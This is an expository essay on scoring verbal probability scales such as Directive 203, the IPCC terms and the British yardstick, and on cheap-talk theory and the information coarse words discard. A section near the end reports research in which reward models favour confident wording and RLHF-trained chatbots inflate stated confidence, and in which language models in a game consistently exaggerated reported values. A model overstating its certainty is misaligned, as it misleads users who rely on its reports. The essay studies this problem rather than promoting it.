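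On the triangle, the border between the challengers meets the middle of the incumbent's straight side, forming a T. Frongillo and Kash draw an example that fails for the same reason, with two cells that share only part of a side. The editor can fix this by asking every reporter both questions, scoring each answer separately, and adding the scores. The two borders then cross, which makes four categories instead of three.

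A scale with no T can still be impossible to elicit honestly. One example has the categories "A", "B", "C" and "too close to call", where the last is a triangle with corners at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6). Outside the triangle, "A" borders "B" where A is twice as likely as B, "B" borders "C" where B is twice as likely as C, and "C" borders "A" where C is twice as likely as A. All four categories are convex and meet corner to corner.

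If a, b and c are the candidates' chances, the expected score of "A" minus that of "B" must be a positive multiple of a − 2b, since it is zero on their border. Likewise, "B" minus "C" must be a positive multiple of b − 2c, and "C" minus "A" a positive multiple of c − 2a. These three differences must sum to zero at every belief, because each expected score is added once and subtracted once. For a, b and c to cancel, the first multiple must be twice the third, the second twice the first, and the third twice the second. The third would then be eight times itself, which is impossible for a positive number, so no scoring rule can elicit these categories honestly. A committee that negotiated each border separately could produce such a scale without noticing the problem.

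This difficulty comes from having a short list of answers. According to a seminar abstract from Caltech's *Bray Theory Workshop*, convexity is enough when the answer varies continuously over a range, but a finite list needs a power diagram, "a stronger condition than convexity". So a grader can sometimes elicit an exact number but not the coarse version, which seems simpler.

The continuity condition matters too. Frongillo and Kash consider asking for the length of the shortest interval that contains half the probability. If half the probability is spread over 0 to 1 and the rest over 4 to 6, the answer is 1. Moving any of the first half to between 1 and 2 changes the answer to 2. An honest scoring rule would have to give "2" a higher expected score than "1" however little probability was moved. But then "2" would still at least tie with "1" when none was moved, even though "2" would be wrong.

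### The IPCC's nested ranges

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has its own scale of verbal probabilities. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues set out the seven terms below in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010). In *Confident, likely, or both?*, a later study of how IPCC authors use this language, Janzwood notes that the panel had not updated the framework since 2010.

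| Term | Range in the guidance | Range if authors use the strongest true term |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 90–99% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 66–90% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 10–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 1–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | 0–1% |

Unlike the ranges in Directive 203, these ranges are nested, so a finding with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely". For a score to treat both terms as correct, they must have the same expected score at every belief from 90% to 100%. But each term's expected score is a straight line in the belief, so two terms that tie over that whole range tie everywhere. "Very likely" would then also be a best answer at 70%, where it is false.

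A grader might require only that no true term ever scores worse than another term. Then "likely", "very likely" and "virtually certain" must all score the same, as must the three lowest terms, which leaves three distinct scores for seven terms. The guidance also permits "more likely than not" for anything above 50%. This term overlaps with both "about as likely as not" and "likely", so those must score the same too. The score could then distinguish only between probabilities above and below 33%.

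The right-hand column of the table avoids these problems. Its ranges meet at 1, 10, 33, 66, 90 and 99%, and the side-bet recipe gives them a score that rewards honest reporting. Mastrandrea and colleagues come close to requiring this reading, since they tell authors to choose the language "that conveys the most information to the reader". But by the printed definitions, "likely" is still true of an outcome the author believes is 95% probable, so an author worried about overstatement can use it for everything above 66% without breaking the scale's rules.

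The guidance also describes the boundaries as "fuzzy", while a score needs exact cut points. This conflict is minor because choosing the wrong adjacent category near a cut point barely worsens the expected score.

### The gaps in the British yardstick

British intelligence analysts use a probability yardstick from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the office that sets their analytic standards. In its widely published form, it has seven ranges with a gap between each pair of neighbors:

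| Term | Range | Beliefs at which it scores best under the midpoint method |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | 0–8.75% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | 8.75–22.5% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | 22.5–37.5% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | 37.5–55% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | 75–91.25% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | 91.25–100% |

The gaps between the yardstick's ranges cover 30 of the 100 percentage points. An analyst who thinks an event has a 52% or 77% chance has no honest word for that belief. Sherman Kent's chart had the same problem on a smaller scale. Under any scoring rule, some word will still score best for these beliefs, and that word will be false by the yardstick's definitions.

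For beliefs inside the ranges, though, the gaps make honest scoring easier. The grader can put each cut point anywhere in the gap between two words, and both words remain best throughout their own ranges. The gaps are wide enough that even the midpoint method, which misplaces every cut point in Directive 203, never makes a false word better than a true one (see the right-hand column). The two tie at exactly 55% and 75%.

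The grader still has to tell analysts what to report when their probability falls in one of the gaps. If the yardstick's owners announced the cut points in the right-hand column, every belief would have a word and the whole scale could be elicited honestly. But "realistic possibility" would then include a 54% chance, which many readers would not expect.

### Labels for the quality of evidence

Intelligence analysts report confidence separately from likelihood, usually as "high", "moderate" or "low". The IPCC has a similar scale with five levels, from "very low" to "very high". It rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combines the two ratings. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn readers not to interpret the result as a probability.

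No payment based only on whether the event happens can elicit an honest label for the strength of an analyst's evidence. Suppose two analysts both believe that an attack has a 60% chance. One has several independent sources, and the other has a single rumor and a general sense of how often such attacks occur. For any combination of probability word and confidence label, both analysts expect 0.6 times the payment if the attack happens plus 0.4 times the payment if it does not. Any given report therefore has the same expected payment for both of them. If "high confidence" pays more on average at 60%, both do best by claiming it. If all the labels pay the same, neither has a reason to choose carefully.

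The power diagram theorem doesn't apply here because the labels don't divide up the beliefs. A belief of 60% needs one label for the first analyst and another for the second.

The IPCC's 2005 guidance defined confidence levels numerically, as judgments of how likely a model, analysis or statement was to be correct, so they could in principle be scored against what turned out to be true. The 2010 guidance kept the names of the levels but dropped the numbers. This separated the quality of evidence from likelihood more clearly on paper, but Janzwood cites continuing criticism that the distinctions between the panel's scales remain unclear.

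Paying on more than one outcome can sometimes reveal the quality of evidence. For example, a coin known to be fair has a 50% chance of landing heads on the next flip, and so does a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 100%, with every value equally likely. But two flips of the fair coin match with probability 1/2, while two flips of the unknown coin match with probability 2/3, because a biased coin tends to land the same way. A bet on whether the flips match therefore distinguishes someone who knows the coin is fair from someone who doesn't know its bias. Intelligence judgments and climate projections seldom allow such a bet, because there is rarely a second outcome with the same unknown probability.

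The practical alternative is to check the label against the evidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues require authors to provide a "traceable account" of the evidence and agreement behind each key finding, so that a reviewer can judge whether "high confidence" was deserved without relying on the outcome. This judgment depends on the reviewer's competence and independence.

### When the belief is itself a range

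An analyst with poor evidence may not have a single probability. They may be willing to say only that the chance of rain is between 50% and 70%. Researchers call this an *imprecise* belief and represent it as a set of probabilities.

*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) proves that no ordinary scoring rule can reward someone for honestly reporting a set of probabilities. Its standard is that an honest report must have at least as high an expected score as any other report, at every probability in the reporter's set. Suppose a reporter knows nothing about the chance of rain and honestly answers "0 to 100%". Their set includes both 0% and 100%, so this answer must score at least as high as any other whether or not it rains. For someone who believes the chance is exactly 60%, "60%" must have at least as high an expected score as "0 to 100%". Since "60%"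 can't score higher in either case, it must score the same in both. The same argument applies to every other report, so a scoring rule can meet the standard only by giving all reports the same score.

The IPCC's nested ranges remain impossible to elicit honestly even if each term is treated as an imprecise belief, so that "likely" means "somewhere between 66% and 100%, and I can't narrow it down". This reading would explain why the ranges overlap, but "likely" would have to score at least as well as "very likely" at every probability from 66% to 100%, and "very likely" at least as well as "likely" from 90% to 100%. The two terms would again tie from 90% to 100% and have to receive the same score.

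Singh and colleagues get around the impossibility by having the reader pay the forecaster a share of what the reader's decision earns. The reader makes that decision by applying a rule to the reported set of probabilities, such as averaging them or preparing for the worst case. If the forecaster knows the rule in advance, honesty is a best response but not the only one. For example, a reader who always uses the middle of the range will act the same way on "50% to 70%", "40% to 80%" and "60%", so the forecaster earns the same from all three.

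To remove these ties, the reader tells the forecaster only how likely each rule is, then picks one at random after receiving the report. For example, the reader might draw a random position within the reported range, take the probability at that position and award 1 minus its Brier score. If the draw falls a quarter of the way up, "50% to 70%" becomes 55%. A forecaster whose true range is 50% to 70%, and who also uses 55% to judge that draw, does best by reporting the true range. Reporting 60% instead would lower the expected score by about 0.0033.

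This only works under demanding assumptions. The forecaster must let the reader's random draw settle the forecaster's own indecision. A forecaster who privately evaluates every draw at 60% would gain the same 0.0033 points by reporting 60% and hiding the range. Singh and colleagues also assume that each probability has its own best action. This isn't true for a reader who is only deciding whether to carry an umbrella, because many different ranges lead to the same choice. The differences in score are also so small that any other reason to look more or less certain could easily outweigh them.

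Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, take a different approach. They keep an ordinary strictly proper score for single forecasts, meaning one for which the true probability is the only best report. They then work out which forecasts a person with an imprecise belief would find acceptable under it. The answer depends on how the person makes decisions. Take someone who has consulted two experts, one at 40% and one at 70%, and gives both opinions standing:

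| How the person decides | Acceptable forecasts |
|---|---|
| Accept a forecast that is best for at least one probability in the set | 40% and 70% |
| Accept a forecast unless some rival is better for every probability in the set | Everything from 40% to 70% |
| Choose the forecast with the best worst case, under the Brier score | 50% |

The rule in the top row recovers the set exactly, even if it has holes, while the rule in the middle row fills in the holes. Both results hold under any strictly proper score. The worst-case rule gives a single number that depends on the score. Under the Brier score, a forecast of 50% loses 0.25 whatever happens, so a cautious person reports 50% if it lies within their range, and otherwise the point in their range nearest to it. Under another proper score that Schervish and colleagues describe, the safe forecast is about 58%. On the Directive 203 scale, a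 person whose range includes both forecasts would therefore write "roughly even chance" under the first score and "likely" under the second, given the same evidence.

Recovering the holes in a set of probabilities can matter. Schervish and colleagues give an example with two experts who agree that two events are independent. One gives the first event a 40% chance and the second a 20% chance, while the other gives them 60% and 80%. Averaging the experts' joint probabilities makes each event 50% likely, but the first becomes 56% likely if the second happens. The average therefore makes the events dependent, which both experts reject.

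To learn someone's set of probabilities this way, an observer has to find out every forecast the person would accept. But the person submits only one forecast for scoring, and the score gives them no reason to reveal the rest.

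## What if the reporter cares how the reader will act?

A scoring rule works only if the reporter cares about the score. An analyst may instead want a minister to take a threat more seriously, and a sales assistant may want a customer to trust a product. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such a reporter can communicate when messages carry no direct penalty and the reader cannot check them. Economists call such messages *cheap talk*.

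In the simplest version, the reporter's belief p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The reader sees the reporter's message and chooses an action a on the same scale, such as a level of precaution. The reader wants a to equal p and loses (a − p)². The reporter wants a to equal p + b and loses (a − p − b)². Both sides know the bias, b. The reader's best response to any message is the average of the beliefs that would lead the reporter to send it.

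A fixed bias can arise from a conflict between wanting to impress the reader and not wanting to mislead them. In *Truth and Deception* (2026), the sender wants the reader's belief to be as high as possible but also incurs a penalty for misleading the reader, which grows with the square of the error. The sender then prefers the reader's belief to be too high by a fixed amount, which shrinks as the penalty becomes more severe.

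### Why exact numbers stop being believable

Suppose b is 0.05 and the reader takes numbers at face value. A reporter who believes 60% will say 65%. Once the reader learns to subtract 5 points, the reporter will say 70%, and once the reader subtracts 10, the reporter will say 75%. The adjustments continue, so exact numbers never have a meaning that both sides can rely on.

Coarse categories can be stable because switching messages changes the reader's action by more than most reporters want. Suppose the only messages are "low" and "high", and the reader responds with actions of 0.2 and 0.7. A reporter who believes 30% wants an action of 0.35, which is closer to 0.2 than to 0.7, so they say "low". At 40%, the ideal action is 0.45, halfway between the two responses. Reporters below 40% therefore say "low" and those above it say "high". The average beliefs in these two ranges are 20% and 70%,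 which match the reader's actions, so the reader has no reason to respond differently.

The same reasoning gives the rule for any number of categories. At each cut point, the reporter's ideal action must be halfway between the reader's two responses. This requires each category to be 4b wider than the one below it. If there are N categories and the lowest has width w, the widths add up to

Nw + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.

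Since w must be positive, N categories are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. With b = 0.05, this quantity is 0.6 for three categories and 1.2 for four, so three is the maximum:

| Category | Beliefs | Width | Reader's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–13.3% | 13.3 points | 0.067 |
| Middle | 13.3–46.7% | 33.3 points | 0.30 |
| High | 46.7–100% | 53.3 points | 0.733 |

The top category is the widest because reporters are keen to use it. It has to include many middling beliefs before the reader's response is low enough to deter reporters whose beliefs fall outside the category from using it.

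Coarser arrangements are also stable, including one in which the reader ignores every message. If b is 0.25 or more, no stable arrangement conveys any information. Under some further assumptions, Sobel and Crawford show that both sides expect to do best with the largest possible number of categories, and that the reader does better as the two sides' interests become closer. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected a faulty proof in the original paper, but the theorem holds.

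The reporter is also worse off when the reader can't trust its numbers. With three categories and b = 0.05, the average loss is about 0.016 for the reader and 0.018 for the reporter. If the reporter could guarantee honest numbers, the reader's loss would fall to zero and the reporter's to 0.0025.

### Seven words with three meanings

A longer list of defined words does not remove this limit. Suppose a reporter with a 5-point bias uses the Directive 203 scale, and the reader starts by acting on the midpoint of each word's printed range. The reporter will say "likely" for beliefs from 53.75% to 72.5%, instead of 55% to 80%, and "almost certain" for anything above 87.25%. When the reader switches to acting on the average belief each word now conveys, the reporter adjusts again and says "almost certain" for anything above about 82%.

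If they keep taking turns, and the reader takes any abandoned word to mean 0%, the reporter eventually stops using the four lowest words. "Likely" then covers 0 to 13%, "very likely" covers 13% to 47%, and "almost certain" covers everything above 47%. These are the three categories in the table under different names.

Coarse reports can therefore result from distorted incentives as well as from a format chosen in advance. An observer who sees only three levels of confidence can't tell from the reports alone whether the reporter lacks finer knowledge, was given only three options, or would not be believed if they were more precise. Replacing the words with percentages would help if the reporter had too few options, but not if more precise reports wouldn't be believed. Seven categories would be credible only if the bias were below about 1.2 percentage points.

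A penalty for stating a false number can restore exact numbers. Suppose the reporter pays the Brier score as a penalty and gains 0.001 for each percentage point by which the reader's action rises. The reporter then does best by overstating p by 5 points. If the reader subtracts 5 points, the reporter has no reason to exaggerate further, because an extra point in the report still raises the action by one point and the penalty rule is unchanged. The reader can then recover p, except near the top of the scale, where the reporter can't add the full 5 points. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes a more general result, in which full disclosure is possible if lies are penalized or readers are credulous, and the scale has no upper limit.

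Their own, more surprising finding is that random errors in transmission can help. With b = 0.1, a reliable channel supports at most two categories, split at 30%, and the reader's average loss is 0.0308. If a random message replaces the real one 1 time in 126, three categories become possible and the loss falls to 0.0300. A reader who receives a low message allows for a possible error and chooses a slightly higher action, which is what the reporter wants. The gain is small, though, and the reader must know the error rate.

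### Do people use vague words to suit themselves?

In laboratory versions of the cheap-talk game, people convey less information as their interests diverge, but often more than the theory predicts. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) cites both findings as background to its tests of language models. People may convey more than predicted because many of them dislike lying.

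In Sobel and Crawford's model, the reader can work out what the reporter's messages mean. Real probability words offer another temptation, because the speaker can change their meaning afterwards. Piercey (2009), in *Motivated reasoning and verbal vs. numerical probability assessment*, tested this in an accounting setting, where people often want to reach a particular conclusion. He predicted that people would justify an optimistic phrase such as "somewhat possible" on the grounds that they could redefine it if things went badly. In his experiment, verbal assessments were more biased than numerical ones, yet people saw them as more justifiable. His dissertation, *Somewhat Possible or Substantial Doubt?* (2006), studied the wording auditors use to reach their preferred conclusion.

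This reason to favor numbers does not come from the cheap-talk theory. Giving words fixed ranges should also reduce bias, but Piercey compared ordinary phrases with numbers, so his experiment does not show how much bias a scale like the directive's would remove.

There is less evidence that intelligence analysts choose vague words to avoid blame. Sherman Kent suspected his colleagues of it, but that was an insider's impression, and there is more research on speakers in general. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which people hedge more when they address someone of higher status or discuss serious consequences. Hedging also protects a speaker's credibility if the claim turns out wrong. An analyst who briefs a minister about a possible attack has all of these reasons to hedge. However, the review also cites work suggesting that people in intelligence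 and medicine tend to prefer numbers, especially when the stakes are high. It is plausible that analysts hedge to avoid blame, but nobody seems to have measured how often they do.

### Do raters and reward models prefer confident wording?

Developers often train chatbots on human approval, using *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Human raters compare pairs of answers, and a second AI system, the *reward model*, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The chatbot then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters like confident answers, this process could reward overstatement even though nobody intended it to.

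People respond to hedges. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), participants accepted 59% of an AI's wrong statements when it made them plainly, but 34% when the researchers added hedges to exactly those statements. In another version, the AI decided when to hedge, and 69% of its hedges fell on errors. Participants accepted 49% of the correct statements that it hedged by mistake, compared with 87% without hedges, though the differences in this version were not statistically significant overall.

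People are sensible to accept hedged statements less often, since that is the purpose of a hedge. But a system rewarded only when people accept its statements would get less reward for hedging, whether the statement was right or wrong. Raters may also judge too early. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which confident speakers are persuasive at first but lose credibility once listeners learn that the speakers were wrong. A rater who only compares two answers may never learn if the confident one was wrong.

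The evidence on reward models is more direct. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave reward models pairs of identical answers, one with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with a random score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently favored the version with the higher score, even when people had rejected the answer.

Zhou and co-authors (2024), whose work Ulmer and colleagues summarize, found a slightly different preference in reward models, which scored plain statements above statements that stress certainty and gave hedged statements negative scores. On this evidence, a chatbot would learn to leave out hedges more than to add expressions of certainty.

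Newer reward models still have the problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including one that led a standard ranking. They compared "The answer is..." with the same answer preceded by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". OpenAI's first Model Spec ranked a hedged wrong answer above a plain wrong one, and a good reward model should do the same. All five preferred the plain wrong answers. Their accuracy at picking the correct answer over a wrong one also fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was hedged.

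Fein and colleagues then tested a three-category scale by adding "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each answer. If the reward models favored honest labels, the label they preferred would correlate with whether they could identify the right answer. The correlation was at most 0.35, and about zero for the weakest model. Removing the part of a model's internal activity linked to the labels raised one correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, but removing too much lowered it to 0.01. The preference for confidence is therefore only partly separable from useful information about correctness.

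### Does training on approval raise stated confidence?

Leng and colleagues asked two pairs of small open models for confidence scores from 0 to 10, before and after training on preferences. After training, the scores were less spread out and clustered near the top. When the researchers trained models themselves, ordinary RLHF generally improved accuracy but worsened calibration.

They also tested whether the reward model was responsible by retraining it to prefer high confidence on answers that people had chosen and low confidence on answers that people had rejected. With this reward model, Llama-3 8B's calibration error on school mathematics problems was 6.44 percentage points lower than with ordinary RLHF, and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher. Asking for confidence scores during training while keeping the original reward model worked less well. This is good evidence that the reward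 model's preference caused part of the overconfidence in these models.

It is less clear how far this applies to other models. Ulmer and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which models' written confidence figures became better calibrated after RLHF, while their internal probabilities became worse calibrated. They also found that phrases stressing certainty outnumbered hedges in three of the four datasets of example conversations they examined, so some overconfidence may come from imitation. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) still lists comparing the same model at successive training stages as a next step.

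The incentives of frontier reasoning models are partly unknown because their reward functions are not public (*Honesty over Accuracy*, 2025). Many developers now also reward correct answers directly, and *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) finds that such schemes can favor either overconfidence or underconfidence, depending on their design. Approval-based training probably raises stated confidence unless something counteracts it, but it is unclear by how much in current commercial chatbots.

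### Does the cheap-talk theory fit a language model?

A chatbot resembles Crawford and Sobel's reporter in some ways. It often has information that the user lacks, it loses nothing directly by sending one message rather than another, and its training may reward it for how people respond. The cluster of high scores that Leng and colleagues found looks like the wide top category in Crawford and Sobel's theory.

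But the cause may simply be a reward model that scores "high confidence" above the other categories, whether the answer is right or wrong. In the theory, low and high reports can both be used because the reporter wants a higher action when p is higher. Such a reward model removes this link. "High" has the best expected score at every belief, so a chatbot that maximizes the reward will never say anything else. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested are not quite this bad, since some of their preferences did vary with correctness.

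The theory also assumes that the reader knows the bias and adjusts for it. A reward model that stays fixed during training does not discount inflated confidence, so it does not stop the inflation. Most users don't know how large the bias is. They may learn to discount a chatbot's claims, but this affects the chatbot's training only if developers collect new ratings or update the reward model.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested eight language models in the game, telling them the true value, the bias and the payoffs, and collected almost 40,000 messages. The theory allowed between two and seven categories, depending on the bias, but the models usually stated the true value plus the bias. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference.

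These reports were not honest, but they were very informative because a reader who knew the bias could subtract it and recover the truth. Anyone who took the reported number at face value would be wrong by the full amount of the bias.

Some models could use the categories when the researchers told them how many there should be. With this hint, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct category in 84% to 99% of messages and GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%, but the four models without extended reasoning never did. The hint usually raised the models' own losses, because the simulated reader had already learned to interpret each model's messages, including its constant exaggeration. The models therefore had no reason to be vague, and the experiment doesn't show what they would do if vagueness lowered their losses. The researchers also gave them the exact value to report, whereas a chatbot that says how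 sure it is must first estimate its own chance of being right.

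## How much information does a coarse scale discard?

"Likely" is less informative than "63%", even when the reporter is honest and the reader knows the range of probabilities each word covers. How much information is lost depends on how the reporter's beliefs are spread, where the cut points lie and what the reader has to decide.

### No reader does better with only the word

A reader who knows that the belief is 63% can work out that its category is "likely" and act as they would have if told only the category. So a reader who uses reports correctly does at least as well with the belief as with the category, whatever the decision.

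If one source of information can be produced from another by dropping detail or adding noise, the original is at least as useful for every decision. This is the easy half of a theory that the statistician David Blackwell began in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the modern version, in which the converse also holds. If one source is at least as useful as another for every decision, the other can be produced from it by dropping detail or adding noise.

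Splitting "likely" into two words therefore can't hurt any reader who understands the new words. But Blackwell's theory doesn't rank Directive 203 above or below a scale of seven equal categories. A reader can't work out either scale's word from the other's, so each scale is better for some readers.

The theory compares reports of the same beliefs, so it does not cover cases where the reporting format changes what the reporter learns or is willing to reveal, such as the two-way bet that encourages research.

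### The loss under the Brier score

A reader who hears a word has to settle on one number for it, m. Using m instead of the belief p raises the expected Brier score by (m − p)². Averaged over all the beliefs that share the word, this cost is lowest when m is their average, and it then equals their variance:

loss = sum over words of (share of reports using the word) × (variance of beliefs within it).

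If the reader uses a number other than the average belief in the category, the square of the difference adds to the loss. Beliefs spread evenly over "likely" have a variance of 0.0052. A reader whose number is 7.5 points away from their average adds 0.0056, more than doubling the loss. The reader can avoid this error with a record of past forecasts. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) shows that the best single number for a group of forecasts is how often the events in that group happened.

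When beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a category of width w contains a share w of them, with variance w²/12, so it adds w³/12 to the loss. With k equal categories the total is

k × (1/k)³/12 = 1/(12k²).

The total variance of the beliefs is 1/12, so a scale with k equal categories discards 1/k² of it. Doubling the number of categories cuts the loss by three quarters.

| Scale, with evenly spread beliefs | Brier loss | Share of variance lost |
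|---|---|---|
| Two equal categories | 0.0208 | 25% |
| Three words, cut points at 45% and 55% | 0.0153 | 18.3% |
| Three equal categories | 0.0093 | 11.1% |
| IPCC terms, using the strongest true term | 0.0053 | 6.3% |
| Directive 203 | 0.0033 | 3.9% |
| British yardstick, with each gap split in the middle | 0.0025 | 3.0% |
| Seven equal categories | 0.0017 | 2.0% |

Measured by Brier score, the seven Directive 203 words are nearly as good as exact numbers. The average score is 0.167 for a reporter who states exact beliefs and 0.170 for one who uses the words.

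The directive's categories still lose almost twice as much as seven equal categories would. A category's loss grows with the cube of its width, so "unlikely" and "likely", each 25 points wide, account for 80% of the total. Splitting each of them in half would give nine words and reduce the share lost from 3.9% to 1.6%.

Real forecasts are unevenly spread and imperfectly calibrated. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, showed how to calculate the loss for any record of forecasts. They applied their method to 4,928 forecasts of whether parts of the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. The exact probabilities had a Brier score of 0.19. Grouping them into a small number of equal bins raised the computed score by up to 25%, and the difference was substantial with five bins or fewer.

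### Are narrow words at the ends worth having?

The Brier score gives Directive 203 little credit for separating 3% from 7%, because the squared difference is only 0.0016. The *logarithmic score*, another proper score, gives more. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the reporter gave to what happened, so the penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, but *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) shows that the logarithmic score weights a threshold c in proportion to 1/(c(1 − c)), so a threshold of 1% gets about 25 times the weight of one at 50%.

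The spread of beliefs matters too. The table below compares evenly spread beliefs with a clustered set, in which 40% of beliefs lie evenly between 0 and 10%, another 40% between 90% and 100%, and the rest evenly in between. The figures are shares of what the exact beliefs gain over always stating the average:

| Beliefs and score | Directive 203 loses | Seven equal categories lose |
|---|---|---|
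| Evenly spread, Brier | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| Evenly spread, logarithmic | 4.8% | 3.7% |
| Clustered at the ends, Brier | 0.65% | 0.62% |
| Clustered at the ends, logarithmic | 1.3% | 2.3% |

The directive's widths do better only in the last row, where the reporter often has extreme beliefs and the score is sensitive to differences between them. Those conditions may fit intelligence work reasonably well, since a warning about an attack can matter even when the probability is 5%. Someone who judged the scale by its Brier score alone would conclude that ODNI had put the cut points in the wrong places.

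Measured by the logarithmic score, rounding loses little information about the event. With evenly spread beliefs, the exact number provides 0.279 bits of information about whether the event will happen, and the directive's word provides 0.265. A common complaint is that rounding throws away most of a number's digits. A whole percentage can take about 100 values and so carries up to 6.6 bits, while one of seven words carries at most 2.8, but most of those bits provide very little information about the event.

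### Adding up many answers

Rounding errors matter less when a reader adds up many reports, because they tend to cancel. The university that wanted to predict enrollment from answers of "high", "medium" or "low" was adding up reports in this way. Kahng and colleagues show that with n students, k equal categories and students' chances spread evenly, the squared error in the estimated total averages n/(12k²). For 1,000 students and three categories that is 9.3, so the estimate is typically off by about three students.

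Chance makes a bigger difference than the coarse answers do. Even if the university knew every student's exact probability, and the students decided independently, the number enrolling would typically miss the prediction by 12.9 students. The coarse answers raise this to 13.3.

But the errors may not cancel. In the worst case, every student's probability lies at the same edge of their category, and the estimate is off by n/(2k), or 167 students. Kahng and colleagues avoid this by randomly shifting the cut points separately for each student and counting the three answers as 0, 50% and 100%. A student with a 30% chance falls into the lowest category 40% of the time and the middle one 60% of the time, which averages to 30%. With this method, the typical error is at most about eight students, whatever the students' true chances are.

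The imprecision of a coarse label matters more when probabilities are multiplied than when they are added. If a plan has four independent steps and an analyst calls each one "likely", the chance that all four succeed could be anywhere from 9% to 41%. On the directive's scale, the plan's success could be either "very unlikely" or "unlikely".

### Fitting the cut points to the beliefs

A designer who knows roughly how beliefs are spread can do better than equal categories. Kahng and colleagues gave each simulated person a known distribution of possible probabilities and fitted that person's cut points to it. A standard clustering algorithm quickly finds the best cut points for squared error, but the researchers prove that finding them for average absolute error is computationally intractable. The fitted categories did significantly better than equal ones.

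Part of that gain comes from reading the answers correctly, since the equal-category method counted every answer as the center of its range. The two effects can be separated in a simple case. Suppose a reporter's beliefs are spread evenly between 60% and 100%, and the scale has three words:

| Method | Brier loss |
|---|---|
| Equal thirds of 0–100%, each word read as its center | 0.0107 |
| Equal thirds of 0–100%, each word read as its true average | 0.0078 |
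| Equal thirds of 60–100%, each word read as its true average | 0.0015 |

Reading the words correctly removes about a quarter of the loss, and moving the cut points removes most of the rest. With the original cut points, no reports get the lowest word and five sixths get the highest.

Stephenson and colleagues mention a scale that may reflect this kind of fitting. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts issued seasonal forecasts in seven categories, with cut points at 10, 20, 40, 50, 60 and 70%. The top category is 30 points wide, but it may discard little information because probabilities above 70% are presumably rare. Each forecast gives the chance that temperatures will fall in a particular third of their usual range, and that chance starts at about 33%.

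In categories with the lowest possible Brier loss, each cut point lies halfway between the average beliefs for the two neighboring words. Otherwise, some beliefs would be closer to the neighboring word's average than to their own. If a grader then replaces each word with its average and applies the Brier score, the best report is the category that contains the actual belief. The midpoint mistake arises only for scales, like the directive's, whose cut points are not halfway between these averages.

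### Readers who have to act

Most readers want to know whether to do something, not to get a low Brier score. In the standard model, a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L, so it is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above C/L, the reader's *action threshold*.

A reader loses nothing by hearing a word instead of an exact number if their action threshold is a cut point of the scale. For example, if "unlikely" starts at 20%, someone who should take a precaution above 20% will take it on hearing "unlikely" or any word for a higher probability, and the exact number would never change that choice.

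Suppose a reader can pay $100,000 to prevent a $1 million loss, so the threshold for paying is 10%. An analyst reports that the loss is "very unlikely", meaning 5% to 20%, and the analyst's beliefs are spread evenly over that range. The average is 12.5%, so the reader should pay. Paying is a mistake in the third of cases where the analyst's belief is below 10%. The belief averages 7.5% in those cases, so the reader spends $100,000 to avoid an expected loss of $75,000. Averaged over all reports of "very unlikely", the mistake costs $8,333, or 0.0083 of the harm at stake. Never paying would be worse, at 0.0333.

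For evenly spread beliefs, the cost of hearing a word of width w is d²/(2w) of the harm, where d is the distance from the reader's threshold to the nearer end of the word's range. It is greatest for a threshold in the middle of the range, where it equals w/8. The next table gives the average loss per forecast, over all words, when the harm is $1 million:

| Action threshold | Directive 203 | Seven equal categories |
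|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0 | $1,250 |
| 10% | $1,250 | $918 |
| 20% | $0 | $1,633 |
| 32.5% | $7,813 | $772 |
| 50% | $1,250 | $2,551 |

Readers with action thresholds of 5%, 20% or 50% should prefer the directive's scale, and those with thresholds of 10% or 32.5% should prefer equal categories. This illustrates Blackwell's point that some scales can't be ranked. For yes/no events, Blackwell's paper also implies that a designer comparing two scales needs to check only readers who act at a threshold, because a scale that is at least as good as another at every threshold is at least as good for every decision.

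### One average for many readers

The Brier loss is twice the average of these decision losses over evenly spread thresholds. To see why, suppose the belief is p and the reader acts on m instead. A reader whose threshold c lies between p and m makes the wrong choice, and this costs |p − c| of the harm. Everyone else chooses as they would have done with the exact belief. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 means adding up the distances from p to m, which gives

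(p − m)²/2.

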